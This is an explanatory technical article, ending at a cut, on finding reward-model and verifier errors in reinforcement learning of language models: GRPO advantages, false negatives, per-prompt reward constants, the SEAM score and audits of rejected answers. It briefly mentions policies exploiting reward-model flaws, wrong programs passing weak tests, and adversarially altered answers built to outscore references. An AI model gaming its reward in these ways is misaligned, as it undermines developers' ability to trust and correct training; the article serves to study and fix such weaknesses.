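# Using low-scoring samples to find weaknesses in reward models during reinforcement learning

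## What a low score can mean

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a prompt, a scorer gives each answer a score, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer is either a reward model, which learns to score answers from human or AI preferences, or a verifier, which checks an answer against a reference or tests and returns pass or fail. A verifier can be a rule, a test suite or another model. Both kinds of scorer make mistakes, and some of the answers they score low are good. Reviewing low-scoring samples may therefore reveal where the scorer is weak, so that developers can make new training data for those weaknesses. Whether this works depends on why the samples scored low and which ranking put them at the bottom.

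A low score can mean that the scorer rejected a good answer, which is called a false negative. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics problem whose reference answer is the interval (−∞, −5), which the policy correctly answers with k < −5. Both expressions describe the same set of numbers, but a checker that compares them by fixed rules can fail to match them and give the answer a reward of 0. In another example, the reference is "1,3" and the policy writes "1 and 3". Training treats such an answer like any other failure and makes the whole text less likely, including the correct reasoning.

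### Verified rewards and the group average

How hard training pushes depends on the other answers to the same problem. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training on verified rewards, has the policy produce several answers, or rollouts, for each prompt. The verifier gives each rollout a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0, and the algorithm turns the reward into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

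Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. With pass-or-fail rewards, a rollout's advantage depends only on whether it passed and on how many rollouts passed and failed. If n⁺ rollouts passed and n⁻ failed, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the advantage of a passing rollout as √(n⁻/n⁺). The advantage of a failing rollout is −√(n⁺/n⁻).

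Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts for the interval problem. Two give the correct answer as an interval, three give it as an inequality, and three are wrong. A verifier that recognised both notations would accept five, and each inequality answer would get an advantage of about +0.77. The rule-based checker accepts only the two interval answers, which get +1.73, while each inequality answer gets −0.58, the same as the wrong answers. So the policy learns, in part, to prefer one notation. The wrong answers also get a smaller penalty, −0.58 instead of the −1.29 they would get with accurate rewards.

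If all eight rollouts use the inequality, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards for this prompt contribute nothing to the update. The same happens if all eight are wrong or all eight pass. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), which subtracts the mean but skips the division, calls the problems that a policy almost never solves within one group the "dead zone". False negatives in an all-fail group take away something the policy could have learned, rather than teaching it something wrong as they do in a mixed group.

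This can be common. In one of the training runs that Xu and colleagues examined, with eight rollouts per prompt, the checker found no correct rollout for 50% of prompts early in training, compared with 35% according to labels from language models. So roughly three in ten of the all-fail groups contained at least one correct answer. How much these groups harm training is harder to establish. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems with no correct rollout and the policy's relative performance. But a weaker policy also fails more problems outright, so the correlation would appear even if all-fail groups did no harm.

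### Reward models and the constant for each prompt

Most questions people ask a language model have no answer key, so a reward model scores the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard training in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. They then collect human choices between two answers to the same prompt and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they train the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

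The second stage usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference. If people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ for prompt x, the loss on that pair is

L = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. The loss is 0.13 for a margin of 2, 0.69 for a margin of 0, and 2.13 for a margin of −2, where the reward model scores the worse answer 2 points higher than the better one.

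In the third stage the policy π maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the policy's distribution over answers moves away from that of a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from the first stage. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. Reward models are imperfect, and without the penalty the policy would eventually exploit their flaws. Training on verified rewards can use the same objective, with the pass-or-fail reward in place of r.

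Adding a constant c(x) to the reward of every answer to prompt x doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss or the ranking of those answers, even if the constant is different for each prompt. The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that two reward functions that differ only by such a term also lead to the same best policy under the KL penalty in the third stage. Subtracting a group average cancels the constant too. Ordinary preference training therefore leaves c(x) undetermined, and a reward of 3 can mean different things on different prompts.

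For example, a reward model might score two answers to prompt A at 4.1 and 3.9, and two answers to prompt B at −1.0 and −3.0. A search for the reward model's weaknesses that starts from the lowest raw reward would start with prompt B. But if people prefer the 3.9 answer on A and the −1.0 answer on B, the reward model is right about B, with a margin of 2.0 and a loss of 0.13, and wrong about A, the prompt with the higher scores, with a margin of −0.2 and a loss of 0.80. Adding 10 to both of B's scores would raise them to 9.0 and 7.0 and put prompt A at the bottom of the list, without changing the reward model's loss or its ranking of either pair. If people had preferred the 4.1 answer on A instead, the same raw scores would contain no error.

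Real reward models need not have large constants, so how much this matters in practice has to be measured. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much of the variation in scores is between prompts and how much is between answers to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers with human helpfulness ratings, the share between prompts was 0.34 to 0.64 for six reward models and about zero for the human ratings of the same answers. Ranking the answers in that dataset by raw reward would therefore, to a large extent, sort them by prompt, in an order that the human ratings don't reflect.

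They also report a contrary result on the older HelpSteer data, where human ratings do differ between prompts. They subtracted from each score the average score of separate reference answers to the same prompt, then kept the top 30% of answers. The average helpfulness of the kept answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. So at least on this data, the part of a raw score that depends on the prompt carries some information about helpfulness. Three of the six models had also been trained on absolute ratings, and a loss that penalises the distance from a rating does fix the per-prompt constant. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory also allows comparisons between answers to different prompts, and human comparisons of this kind would presumably help too. But even when the constant is fixed,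 a low raw score is only evidence of a poor answer, and someone looking for the reward model's weaknesses needs evidence that it scored the answer wrongly.

### Four rankings that share a name

"Low-scoring" can refer to at least four orderings, and they pick out different samples.

| Ranking | What it orders | What it requires | What a place at the bottom indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Single answers from all prompts | Scores only | A poor answer, a scoring error, or just a low constant for that prompt |
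| Reward within a group | Answers to one prompt | Several answers to that prompt | The answer scored below its siblings; all of them may be good |
| Margin | Preference pairs | A label for which answer is better | If negative, the reward model disagrees with the label |
| SEAM score | Prompts | A good answer to each prompt, worse answers made for comparison, and the policy's probabilities | The reward model probably misjudges answers the policy might give |

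The last row matters most for the history of the idea because Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, turned low scores into a diagnostic. They took the 20% of prompts in their training set with the lowest SEAM scores, rather than the lowest raw rewards, and built new data from them for both the reward model and the policy. SEAM, short for the "seamlessness" between the two models, estimates how badly the reward model misjudges answers to a prompt, weighted by how likely the policy is to give them. The values are negative because the calculation uses logarithms of probabilities, and lower values are worse. They only show how prompts compare with one another, so any dataset has a lowest 20%, but there is no threshold below which a prompt counts as faulty.

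Collecting the answers with the lowest reward would be a misreading of that paper and would produce the wrong samples. In the example above, both answers to prompt A have higher rewards than any answer to prompt B, but prompt A could easily have the worse SEAM score if the policy often writes answers like the one that scored 4.1.

If GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the two answers to prompt A get advantages of +1 and −1, and so do the two answers to prompt B. A score gap of 0.2, which could be due to chance, then produces the same advantages as a gap of 2.0.

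### Why an answer gets a low reward

The plainest cause is a bad answer, and in that case the scorer has done its job.

A low score can also be a false negative, where the answer is good but the scorer missed it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the reference answer is 1/3. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found that a full stop or a line break after a correct answer can be enough to get it rejected. Xin also distinguishes rejections from crashes. If a checker crashes on an answer and the training code records a 0, the answer looks like a failure even though it was never judged.

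A third possibility is that the prompt, the reference or the test is at fault. If the answer key is wrong, a verifier can reject a correct answer even when it makes the comparison accurately. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites wrong reference solutions for 11% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It also cites a study in which 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote for code repairs were defective and rejected even the reference repair. Some formal proof benchmarks contain statements that nobody can prove. A low score on one of these is accurate, but no answer could earn a higher one, so the model can learn nothing from the prompt. A rejection caused by a wrong key can also count as a false negative, since the designer wanted to reward that answer, but the fix is to correct the key, and new training data for the scorer would be wasted.

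Finally, a low score can be noise. A judge model that samples its verdicts may fail an answer once and pass it the next time, and Gupta and Joshi note that penalising answers for running past the length limit also acts like noise in the reward. They call an error random if, once we know whether the answer is correct, the error does not depend on the prompt or the answer's wording. An error is systematic if it depends on something in the answer, such as its format. The rejection of k < −5 is systematic, and the policy can learn to avoid it by changing notation. Random errors have no pattern that new training data could address. Scoring an answer again helps detect them only if the scorer's verdicts can vary, since a fixed rule will repeat its mistake.

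A verifier gives a score of 0 whichever of the four causes is responsible. In the group of eight rollouts, the three inequality answers and the three wrong ones therefore receive the same reward, and only a judgement from outside the scorer can tell them apart.

### The errors that low scores leave out

Setting true quality against score gives four cases.

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
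| **Good answer** | Correct acceptance | False negative |
| **Bad answer** | False positive | Correct rejection |

For a verifier, write r* for the reward the designer intends and r̃ for the reward the verifier returns. Gupta and Joshi define two error rates:

- ρ⁺ = P(r̃ = 1 | r* = 0), the false-positive rate: the share of bad answers that the verifier accepts.
- ρ⁻ = P(r̃ = 0 | r* = 1), the false-negative rate: the share of good answers that it rejects.

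If errors depend only on whether the answer is right, the expected reward is ρ⁺ for a bad answer and 1 − ρ⁻ for a good one. The gap between them, 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, is the signal that remains after the group average is subtracted. This is a strong assumption. Cai and colleagues base their corrections on it but accept that real verifiers often violate it. It also doesn't hold in the interval problem, where the error depends on notation.

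Applying the table to a reward model requires a cut-off between high and low scores, but the constants make a shared cut-off unreliable. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a raw-score threshold that kept 30% of answers on one part of HelpSteer. On HelpSteer2, the same threshold kept 46 to 60% of answers for five of their six models.

ρ⁻ is the proportion of good answers that a verifier rejects, which is easy to confuse with the proportion of rejected answers that are good. If 400 of 1,000 answers are good, a verifier with ρ⁻ = 0.25 and ρ⁺ = 0.10 rejects 100 good answers and 540 bad ones, so about 16% of the rejected answers are good. If the policy improves until 800 of its 1,000 answers are good, the same verifier with the same error rates rejects 200 good answers and 180 bad ones, and the proportion rises to 53%. This may partly explain why, as *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports,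 false negatives from rule-based verifiers are more of a problem with stronger policies. The best-known figure in this literature, the 38.5% that Xu and colleagues found for one checker, is the proportion of rejected answers that were good. Xin mistakenly calls it a false-negative rate, but calculating ρ⁻ would also require knowing how many good answers the checker accepted.

In the first batch of 1,000, the verifier also accepted 60 bad answers, none of which are on the list of low scores. Someone could judge all 640 rejected answers perfectly, find all 100 false negatives, and still have no idea what ρ⁺ is. Ranking by margin or by SEAM partly avoids this limit, because both can detect a worse answer that outscored a better one, but someone must first supply the better answer or the label. Meanwhile, training makes those 60 bad answers more likely, and the resulting damage is hard to predict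 from an error rate. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found in controlled experiments that the overall error rate was a poor guide to whether training only slowed, levelled off or collapsed.

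## Ranking prompts by the mismatch between reward model and policy

The SEAM score came out of an experiment in which better policies and reward models stopped giving better results. In June 2024 Lu and colleagues built ten policies and ten reward models from LLaMA-2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter language model, and ran reinforcement learning on every pairing. They varied the models' quality by changing the amount of training data. The data came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users vote on the answers. Nine of the policies learned from 50 to 10,000 example answers, and the tenth was the unchanged pretrained model. Nine of the reward models learned from 50 to 100,000 preference pairs, and the tenth had an untrained scoring layer.

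Lu and colleagues measured a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs that it ranked correctly. They measured a policy, both before and after reinforcement learning, by the average mark from 1 to 10 that GPT-4 gave its answers to 1,000 test questions. Up to a point, a better reward model or a better starting policy led to a better final policy. Beyond that point, improving either one brought no further gain, which they call the saturation phenomenon.

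This ceiling could have many causes. A model of this size may have little left to gain from Stack Exchange data, for instance, and each run lasted only 200 training steps. Lu and colleagues looked for the cause in the fit between the reward model and the policy. They first checked that each model still worked on the prompts for reinforcement learning. The policy kept 96% of its usual performance, and the reward model still scored reference answers above worse ones. The remaining possibility was that the reward model scored the policy's own answers inaccurately, since these may differ from the answers in the preference data.

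### How often the reward model and people disagree

To test this, the researchers had two policies of different quality answer the same 1,000 prompts. Annotators with expertise in computer science chose the better answer in each pair without knowing which policy had written it, and the best reward model ranked the same pairs. The reward model disagreed with the annotators on about 40% of pairs according to the body of the paper, but on 35% according to the abstract, and the difference is not explained. A repeat of the analysis with larger base models fits the higher figure, with the reward model matching human preference on 60.5% of pairs at 7 billion parameters, 60.7% at 13 billion and 60.4% at 70 billion.

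Lu and colleagues conclude that scaling up the models does not remove the mismatch. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the larger reward models were hardly more accurate, with scores of 66.1%, 66.9% and 67.6% on ordinary preference data. (The paper lists these percentages under the policy and scores of 5.24 to 5.35 under the reward model, but the scales only make sense the other way round.) With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of each match rate is about 1.5 percentage points, which is as large as the whole gain in accuracy.

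The mismatch itself looks smaller in the same numbers. The 7-billion-parameter reward model misranked about 34% of ordinary pairs from human preference data and 39.5% of the pairs that the policies wrote, so most of its errors were not specific to the policies' answers. The gap of 5 or 6 points could mean that the model is worse at ranking the policies' answers in particular. But the two answers in these pairs may also have been closer in quality, and so harder to rank, and the paper does not report how often the annotators agreed with one another.

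Other researchers have found a similarly weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that the best language models came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) offers an explanation, which Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) summarise in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Policy-gradient training progresses slowly when the rewards for the policy's answers hardly vary, even if every ranking is correct. This lack of variation might also produce saturation, and a score based on misrankings would not detect it.

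### Turning the disagreement into a score

Lu and colleagues then removed the prompts that showed a disagreement and trained again with the best policy and the best reward model. The final policy was significantly better than one trained on all the prompts (p < 0.05). SEAM is meant to get this benefit without human labeling.

The definition takes a prompt x, a reward model r, and the fine-tuned policy π as it is before reinforcement learning. It sums the reward model's misjudgements, weighted by the policy's probabilities:

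S(x) = ∫ π(y | x) · ε(x, y) dP_h(y)

Here P_h is the distribution of answers that the reward model misjudges, and ε(x, y) is the size of the error. Errors count more on answers that the policy gives often, and not at all on answers it never gives. Although the paper calls this quantity "seamlessness", a larger value means a worse fit between the reward model and the policy.

Nobody can compute this over all possible answers. The practical version uses a fixed set of answers y₁, …, y_N, each of them meant to be worse than a reference answer y_ref:

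SEAM(x) = Σᵢ π(yᵢ | x) · ε(x, yᵢ)

ε(x, yᵢ) = max{ r(x, yᵢ) − r(x, y_ref), 0 }

The misjudgement is the gap between the two rewards if the reward model ranks the worse answer above the reference answer, and zero otherwise. In the earlier example, the reward model gave 4.1 to the worse answer to prompt A and 3.9 to the better one, so the misjudgement is 0.2. On prompt B it scored the better answer 2 points higher, so the misjudgement is 0. The constant for each prompt cancels, as it does in the margin.

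### Where the worse answers come from

Lu and colleagues tried three ways of making the worse answers, each with 30 answers per prompt. The likelihoods in the table come from their best policy. Each is an average of the answer's log probability divided by its length. The last column converts this average into a typical probability per token.

| Method | What the worse answers are | Log-likelihood per token | Probability per token |
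|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Deliberately flawed answers to the same question | −1.81 | 16% |
| Retrieval | Good answers to similar questions | −3.07 | 5% |
| Adversarial attack | Answers altered until the reward model scores them above the reference | −9.17 to −9.87 | 0.01% or less |

The GPT-4 version gives GPT-4 the question and the reference answer and asks for 30 answers with factual errors, misunderstandings of the question, irrelevant information or bad grammar. The retrieval version searches more than a million Stack Exchange questions for 30 whose cosine similarity to the prompt is between 0.8 and 0.9, and uses their reference answers. To measure similarity, a separate model turns each question into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The cosine similarity is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

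Retrieval builds on Contrast Instructions, a test for reward models from *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024). One example pairs the questions "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and "What does ROM stand for in computing?" The answer "Random Access Memory" is right for RAM and wrong for ROM, so a reward model can only rank the two answers correctly if its reward depends on the question. Averaged over four datasets, standard reward models ranked 75.6% of ordinary preference pairs correctly but only 53.6% of the contrast pairs. On Stack Exchange they ranked 50.1% of the contrast pairs correctly, no better than guessing, while people got 81%.

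Lu and colleagues treat the borrowed answer as always worse, but people did not pick the original in about a fifth of cases, which is a problem for SEAM. This estimate is rough, because it rests on 100 examples that three of the paper's authors judged by majority vote. Some of the disagreements will be human mistakes. In others, a good answer to a closely related question may also have been a good answer to the original, and SEAM would then count a correct ranking as an error.

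The reward model's 50.1% raises another doubt. Shen and colleagues got that figure from the public reward model of StackLLaMA, an open training recipe for Stack Exchange data, and Lu and colleagues followed the same recipe. If Lu and colleagues' reward models also barely took the question into account, the reward would depend mainly on the style of the answer. A prompt would then get a bad SEAM score because the reward model scored its reference answer low compared with 30 other Stack Exchange answers, which has little to do with what the policy writes.

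Contrast pairs may still be useful as training data. Shen and colleagues trained one policy with a standard reward model and a second with a reward model that had also been trained on contrast pairs. On 500 questions, human raters preferred the second policy 42.2% of the time and the first 31.1% of the time, and were unsure about the rest. The second policy's answers were more useful, but hardly any more factual or relevant.

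The adversarial version did worst in the filtering experiment below. Software alters a poor answer until the reward model scores it above the reference, so every answer in the set exposes an error in the reward model. But the result is usually garbled text that the policy would almost never write, and an error on text the policy never writes does no harm because training never rewards that text. With these answers, a prompt's score mostly reflects how far the software raised the reward. The GPT-4 version did best, and its answers were also the ones the policy was most likely to write. This fits Lu and colleagues' explanation, although the three sets of answers also differ in other ways, such as the kinds of mistakes they contain.

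### The sign of the printed formula

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls very quickly with length. At a log-likelihood of −1.8 per token, an answer of 10 tokens has a probability of about 1 in 66 million, and an answer of 100 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁸. In the sum above, the shortest answers would therefore drown out the rest. To remove this bias, Lu and colleagues take the logarithm of the probability and divide it by the length, which is why SEAM scores are negative. They don't print the resulting formula, but if the new quantity takes the place of π(yᵢ | x), it is

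SEAM(x) = Σᵢ [log π(yᵢ | x) / length(yᵢ)] · ε(x, yᵢ)

Suppose the reward model misjudges two answers by the same amount, 0.5. The policy often writes text like the first answer, which has a log-likelihood of −1.8 per token, and almost never writes text like the second, which has −9.2. These log-likelihoods are close to those of GPT-4's answers and the adversarial attacks, respectively.

| | Answer the policy often gives | Answer it almost never gives |
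|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood per token | −1.8 | −9.2 |
| Misjudgement | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contribution under the printed formula | −0.9 | −4.6 |
| Contribution with the probability per token and a minus sign | −0.083 | −0.00005 |

Lower values are worse, so under the printed formula the answer that the policy almost never gives makes the prompt look about five times as bad as the common answer does. According to the definition, the rare answer should count for almost nothing. The formula multiplies by the logarithm of an answer's probability, which is more negative for less likely answers, so they contribute more instead of less.

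One way to repair this, shown in the last row, is to use the probability per token itself, with a minus sign in front. The score is then still negative and lower values are still worse, but likely answers count for more. Taking the logarithm of the whole sum would usually give negative scores too, but it would not work because the prompts with the fewest errors would score lowest. Lu and colleagues remove low-scoring prompts because those are supposed to be the bad ones.

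This interpretation is based on the printed formulas, and the experiments may have used different ones. The README in Lu and colleagues' code repository repeats the abstract and contains no formula, so it doesn't show which were used. Anyone who wants to reuse SEAM should first check the sign and the weight in the code.

The mistake, if it is one, may have changed the rankings less than the example suggests. If all the worse answers have similar likelihoods, the weight is nearly constant and the ranking depends mostly on the misjudgements. For example, a change in log-likelihood from −1.5 to −2.1 per token changes a contribution by 40%, whereas the misjudgement can vary from zero to several points. In that case, the experiments mainly tested the misjudgement term and give little evidence that weighting by the policy's probabilities helps. The paper doesn't include a ranking by misjudgement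 alone, which would have isolated the effect of the weighting.

### Removing the prompts with the lowest scores

In the main test, Lu and colleagues removed the 20% of prompts with the lowest SEAM scores and ran reinforcement learning on the rest, using the five best policies and the five best reward models, where saturation had set in. Filtering led to better final policies, with an improvement of 4.5% according to the abstract. Removing a random 20% of prompts made no significant difference. With the GPT-4 version, saturation was also weaker, as results still improved somewhat with better starting models.

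The random control rules out the possibility that any reduction in dataset size would have improved results. Filtering probably didn't shorten training either. A run of 200 steps with 32 answers per step uses 6,400 answers, so as long as more than 6,400 prompts remain, filtering changes which prompts the policy trains on but not how much it trains.

The gain is modest. If the 4.5% is relative to the fine-tuned policies' mark of roughly 5 out of 10, it amounts to about a quarter of a point. The version that worked best is also somewhat circular, because GPT-4 both wrote its poor answers and marked the final policies. This version removes the prompts on which the reward model disagrees with GPT-4, and training on the rest should raise GPT-4's marks whether or not people would like the answers better. The retrieval version, which doesn't use GPT-4 to make its answers, also helped, though less,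 so circularity is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Marks from human raters would have been a better test.

With the best policy and the best reward model, Lu and colleagues also tried removing 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the prompts. Performance rose up to about 40% and then gradually fell, presumably because removing more prompts discarded more useful ones than harmful ones. They used 20% in the other experiments and call it a practical choice, although 40% performed better here. The curve comes from a single pair of models, so it doesn't support 40% as a general recommendation.

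Lu and colleagues had human judgements for 1,000 prompts, so they could have tested more directly whether a low SEAM score predicts that people will disagree with the reward model. They don't report this comparison. The filtering experiment shows that the flagged prompts were, on average, bad to train on, but a prompt can be bad for other reasons, such as an unclear question.

Filtering also leaves the reward model unchanged. The policy avoids training on the prompts that expose the weakness, but it also learns nothing from them. A later section covers the alternative of making new training data from the flagged prompts.

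### How much the flagged prompts depend on the models

If SEAM measures the fit between a particular policy and a particular reward model, a different pair should produce a different list. Lu and colleagues compared the lowest 20% of prompts for three pairs: the best policy with the best reward model, the third-best with the third-best, and the fifth-best with the fifth-best. The lists for the best and third-best pairs shared 72% of their prompts. The overlap was 69% between the third-best and fifth-best pairs, and 64% between the best and fifth-best.

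Two random lists of this size would share about 20% of their prompts, so the scores clearly reflect something stable, but it may not be the fit between two models. A wrong or badly written reference answer would make a prompt look bad with any reward model, and so would a supposedly worse answer that is actually fine. If several different model pairs flag a prompt, its reference answer is therefore worth checking before anyone spends money on new training data for it.

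The remaining 28 to 36% of each list changed with the models. Because the policy and the reward model changed together, the comparison can't show which one caused the difference. All of these models also came from the same base model and the same kind of data, so the overlap could be smaller for models with less in common.

### Later tests of the idea

No direct replication of SEAM seems to have been published. The closest later test is by Shang and colleagues, who studied which reward errors harm training. Their theory covers policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, in a simplified setting with one prompt, a simple type of policy and exact gradients.

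One of their results supports the definition of SEAM and goes against the printed formula. Suppose two policies start out identical. One trains on the true rewards, while the other trains on rewards that are wrong for a certain set of answers. The two policies stay within a distance δ of each other up to training time T if the starting probability of the wrongly scored answers is at most

2δ / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

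where Δ is the largest error in the reward and B is a bound on the size of the numbers that represent each answer. The distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of answers. So errors on sufficiently unlikely answers are harmless, just as the definition assumes. But the permitted probability shrinks exponentially as T grows, so the guarantee is much weaker for a long run. An answer that the policy almost never gives at the start could become common later, and SEAM uses the probabilities from the start.

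Shang and colleagues also point out that SEAM doesn't account for the policy's average reward on a prompt. An answer generally becomes more likely only if its reward is above that average, as with the group average in GRPO. Suppose a reference answer has a reward of 1.0 and a worse answer has a reward of 1.5. SEAM assigns a misjudgement of 0.5 regardless of the policy's average. If the policy's answers average 3.0, training will usually make both answers less likely, and the misranking does little damage. If they average 0, training pushes the policy towards both answers, and more strongly towards the worse one if the two start out equally likely.

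Some reward errors can help training. In one simulation, the best answer had a reward of 1, a mediocre answer had 0.8 and all the others had −1. The policy started out more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one, so training concentrated on the mediocre answer and then stalled. When the experimenters wrongly gave the mediocre answer a reward of −1, the policy learned to give the best answer without stalling. A low reward for a reference answer may therefore not be worth correcting if that answer is only mediocre and the policy could learn to give a better one.

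They then tested which measure of a reward model's quality best predicted how much the policy improved, using four language models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters. They trained each model with 13 reward models and used a separate reward model to stand in for the true rewards. In most cases, ordinary accuracy did worse than a version that doesn't penalize a misranking if all the worse answers score below the policy's average. Weighting the examples by the policy's probabilities was "not consistently helpful". A reversed sign can't explain this, because the weights were probabilities corrected for length, as in the repaired formula above. None of the measures predicted the improvement well. The correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative.

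This weakens the case for the policy weight, which distinguishes SEAM from a plain count of misrankings. It doesn't refute SEAM, because Shang and colleagues compared whole reward models, whereas SEAM ranks prompts for one reward model. Anyone building a ranking today could reasonably try the misjudgement term alone first, and perhaps ignore misjudgements below the policy's average reward.

Another approach is to reduce the mismatch instead of measuring it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing an answer, into the reward model so that the rewards can adapt as the policy changes. The paper proves that this lowers an upper bound on the reward error if the added information is well enough aligned with the reward. Lowering the bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error, and the method doesn't produce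 a list of prompts that a person could inspect.

### What SEAM needs

SEAM needs a good reference answer for every prompt, since it treats any reward above the reference answer's as a mistake. Stack Exchange has plenty of reference answers, but many of the prompts that people send to a language model don't come with one. The 30 worse answers per prompt also add computation, since the reward model and the policy both have to process 300,000 of them for 10,000 prompts.

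Because the score is only relative, it also works poorly on a dataset with few errors. Prompts with no misrankings all score exactly 0, so if they make up more than 80% of the dataset, the lowest-scoring 20% will include some of them, chosen more or less at random.

The introduction to *It Takes Two* describes computing SEAM "throughout the RL training phase", but the experiments used checkpoints from before reinforcement learning began. The scores therefore reflect the policy at the start of training and may go out of date as its answers change. Lu and colleagues suggest recomputing them between rounds of training but did not test this.

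SEAM also never uses answers sampled from the policy. The 30 worse answers come from GPT-4, from other users or from an attack, and weighting them by the policy's probabilities is supposed to make up for this. Sampling from the policy would make the weights unnecessary, because likelier answers would appear more often. But someone would then have to judge which answers were worse, since this wouldn't be known in advance.

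## Checking low-reward outputs to find what is at fault

SEAM estimates where a reward model goes wrong without anyone reading the policy's answers. In an audit, which is slower but more direct, someone samples low-scoring answers and judges each one by a standard independent of the reward model. The results can be used to estimate how many low scores were undeserved, and the individual cases show why.

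Most published audits examine verifiers, and the low-scoring answers are all those the verifier rejected. For a reward model, the low-scoring answers should be those that scored low compared with other answers to the same prompt, because the lowest raw rewards may only reflect a constant shared by all answers to a prompt. The judge then compares a low-scoring answer with a higher-scoring one and counts an error if the reward model ranked the pair wrongly.

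### Logging and sampling

The training code should save the prompt, full answer, reward and training step of every rollout. The step matters because the kinds of outputs that score low change as the policy improves. The log should also record checker crashes separately from rejections. When Xin tested four mathematics checkers on correct answers, one returned a verdict on only 87.3% of them but accepted every answer it judged. Looser matching rules would not have helped that checker, because all its failures were parsing errors.

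Auditors can judge a run only from what was logged. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) rechecked 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. The runs came from computer-use agents, language models that operate websites and desktop software. Two other language models judged each run from the agent's reasoning, its actions and the screenshots. Without the screenshots, the number of false negatives (successful runs marked as failures) that they found fell from 14 to 8 for one judge and from 10 to 6 for the other.

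The sample should be random. Picking the lowest scores or the strangest answers may find errors quickly, but it can't show how common they are. If the pile mixes several types of task, it helps to sample at random within each type, so that rare types get enough cases. The overall share is then the average of each type's share, weighted by how much of the pile that type makes up. Suppose algebra makes up 90% of the pile and geometry 10%, and the auditor judges 100 answers of each. If 5 of the algebra answers and 30 of the geometry answers are correct, the estimated share of correct answers in the whole pile is 7.5%. Dividing 35 by 200 would wrongly give 17.5%.

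Dong and colleagues pooled 57 runs from OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, with 23 or 24 from each of four web benchmarks. They applied no weights, so their overall result describes this particular mixture.

### Judging without seeing the score

Whoever judges the answers should not know their scores. A judge who knows that a checker rejected an answer may look for a reason to agree with the checker, or to disagree if they are hunting for false negatives. If every answer in the batch scored low, the judge could infer the scores even when they are hidden, so the auditor should mix in some high-scoring answers too.

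The best-known audit in this area did not meet this standard. Xu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write four answers to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. They kept the 226,000 answers that gave a final result in the required format but were rejected by Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker. Two language models then compared each of these with the reference answer. Both models accepted 87,000 (38.5%), and Xu and colleagues counted only those as correct. However, they had told the models to look for false negatives, and all four worked examples in the instructions showed an answer that should pass.

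This could have made the judges too lenient, but a manual check suggests that it did little harm. Of 200 random answers from the 87,000, only one was wrong. The check excluded answers that one or both judges rejected, so it can't show how many correct answers they missed. The judges also relied on the same answer key as the checker. If the key was wrong, they, like the checker, would probably have rejected the correct answer, although they did identify three faulty keys. The 38.5% therefore mostly measures failures to match an answer with its key. To find errors in the key, a judge has to solve the problem or use a separately produced solution.

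Judges also disagree. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, two groups of people re-judged 104 of the 150 runs without seeing the language models' labels or each other's. The share of benchmark verdicts judged wrong on these runs ranged from 7.7% for one language model to 20.2% for one human group. The 104 runs included every case on which the two models had disagreed, so judges would probably agree more often on an ordinary sample. Even so, an estimate from a single judge can be off by much more than its margin of error.

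Language models are cheap judges, but they may struggle to spot the mistakes of a strong policy. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a study of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, Zhang (2026) had several language models judge programs by reading them, without running them. Some programs were correct, and others were wrong but had passed a weak set of tests. Zhang measured how often a judge would rate a random correct program above a random wrong one, where guessing gives 50%. The judges scored 79% to 96% on programs from policies of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. But when two much stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, judged their own and each other's programs, they scored only 59% to 64%. Zhang presents this result as exploratory, and it covers a single benchmark, but it is still a good reason to run the code or to have people check the judge on the current policy's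 answers.

### Deciding what is at fault

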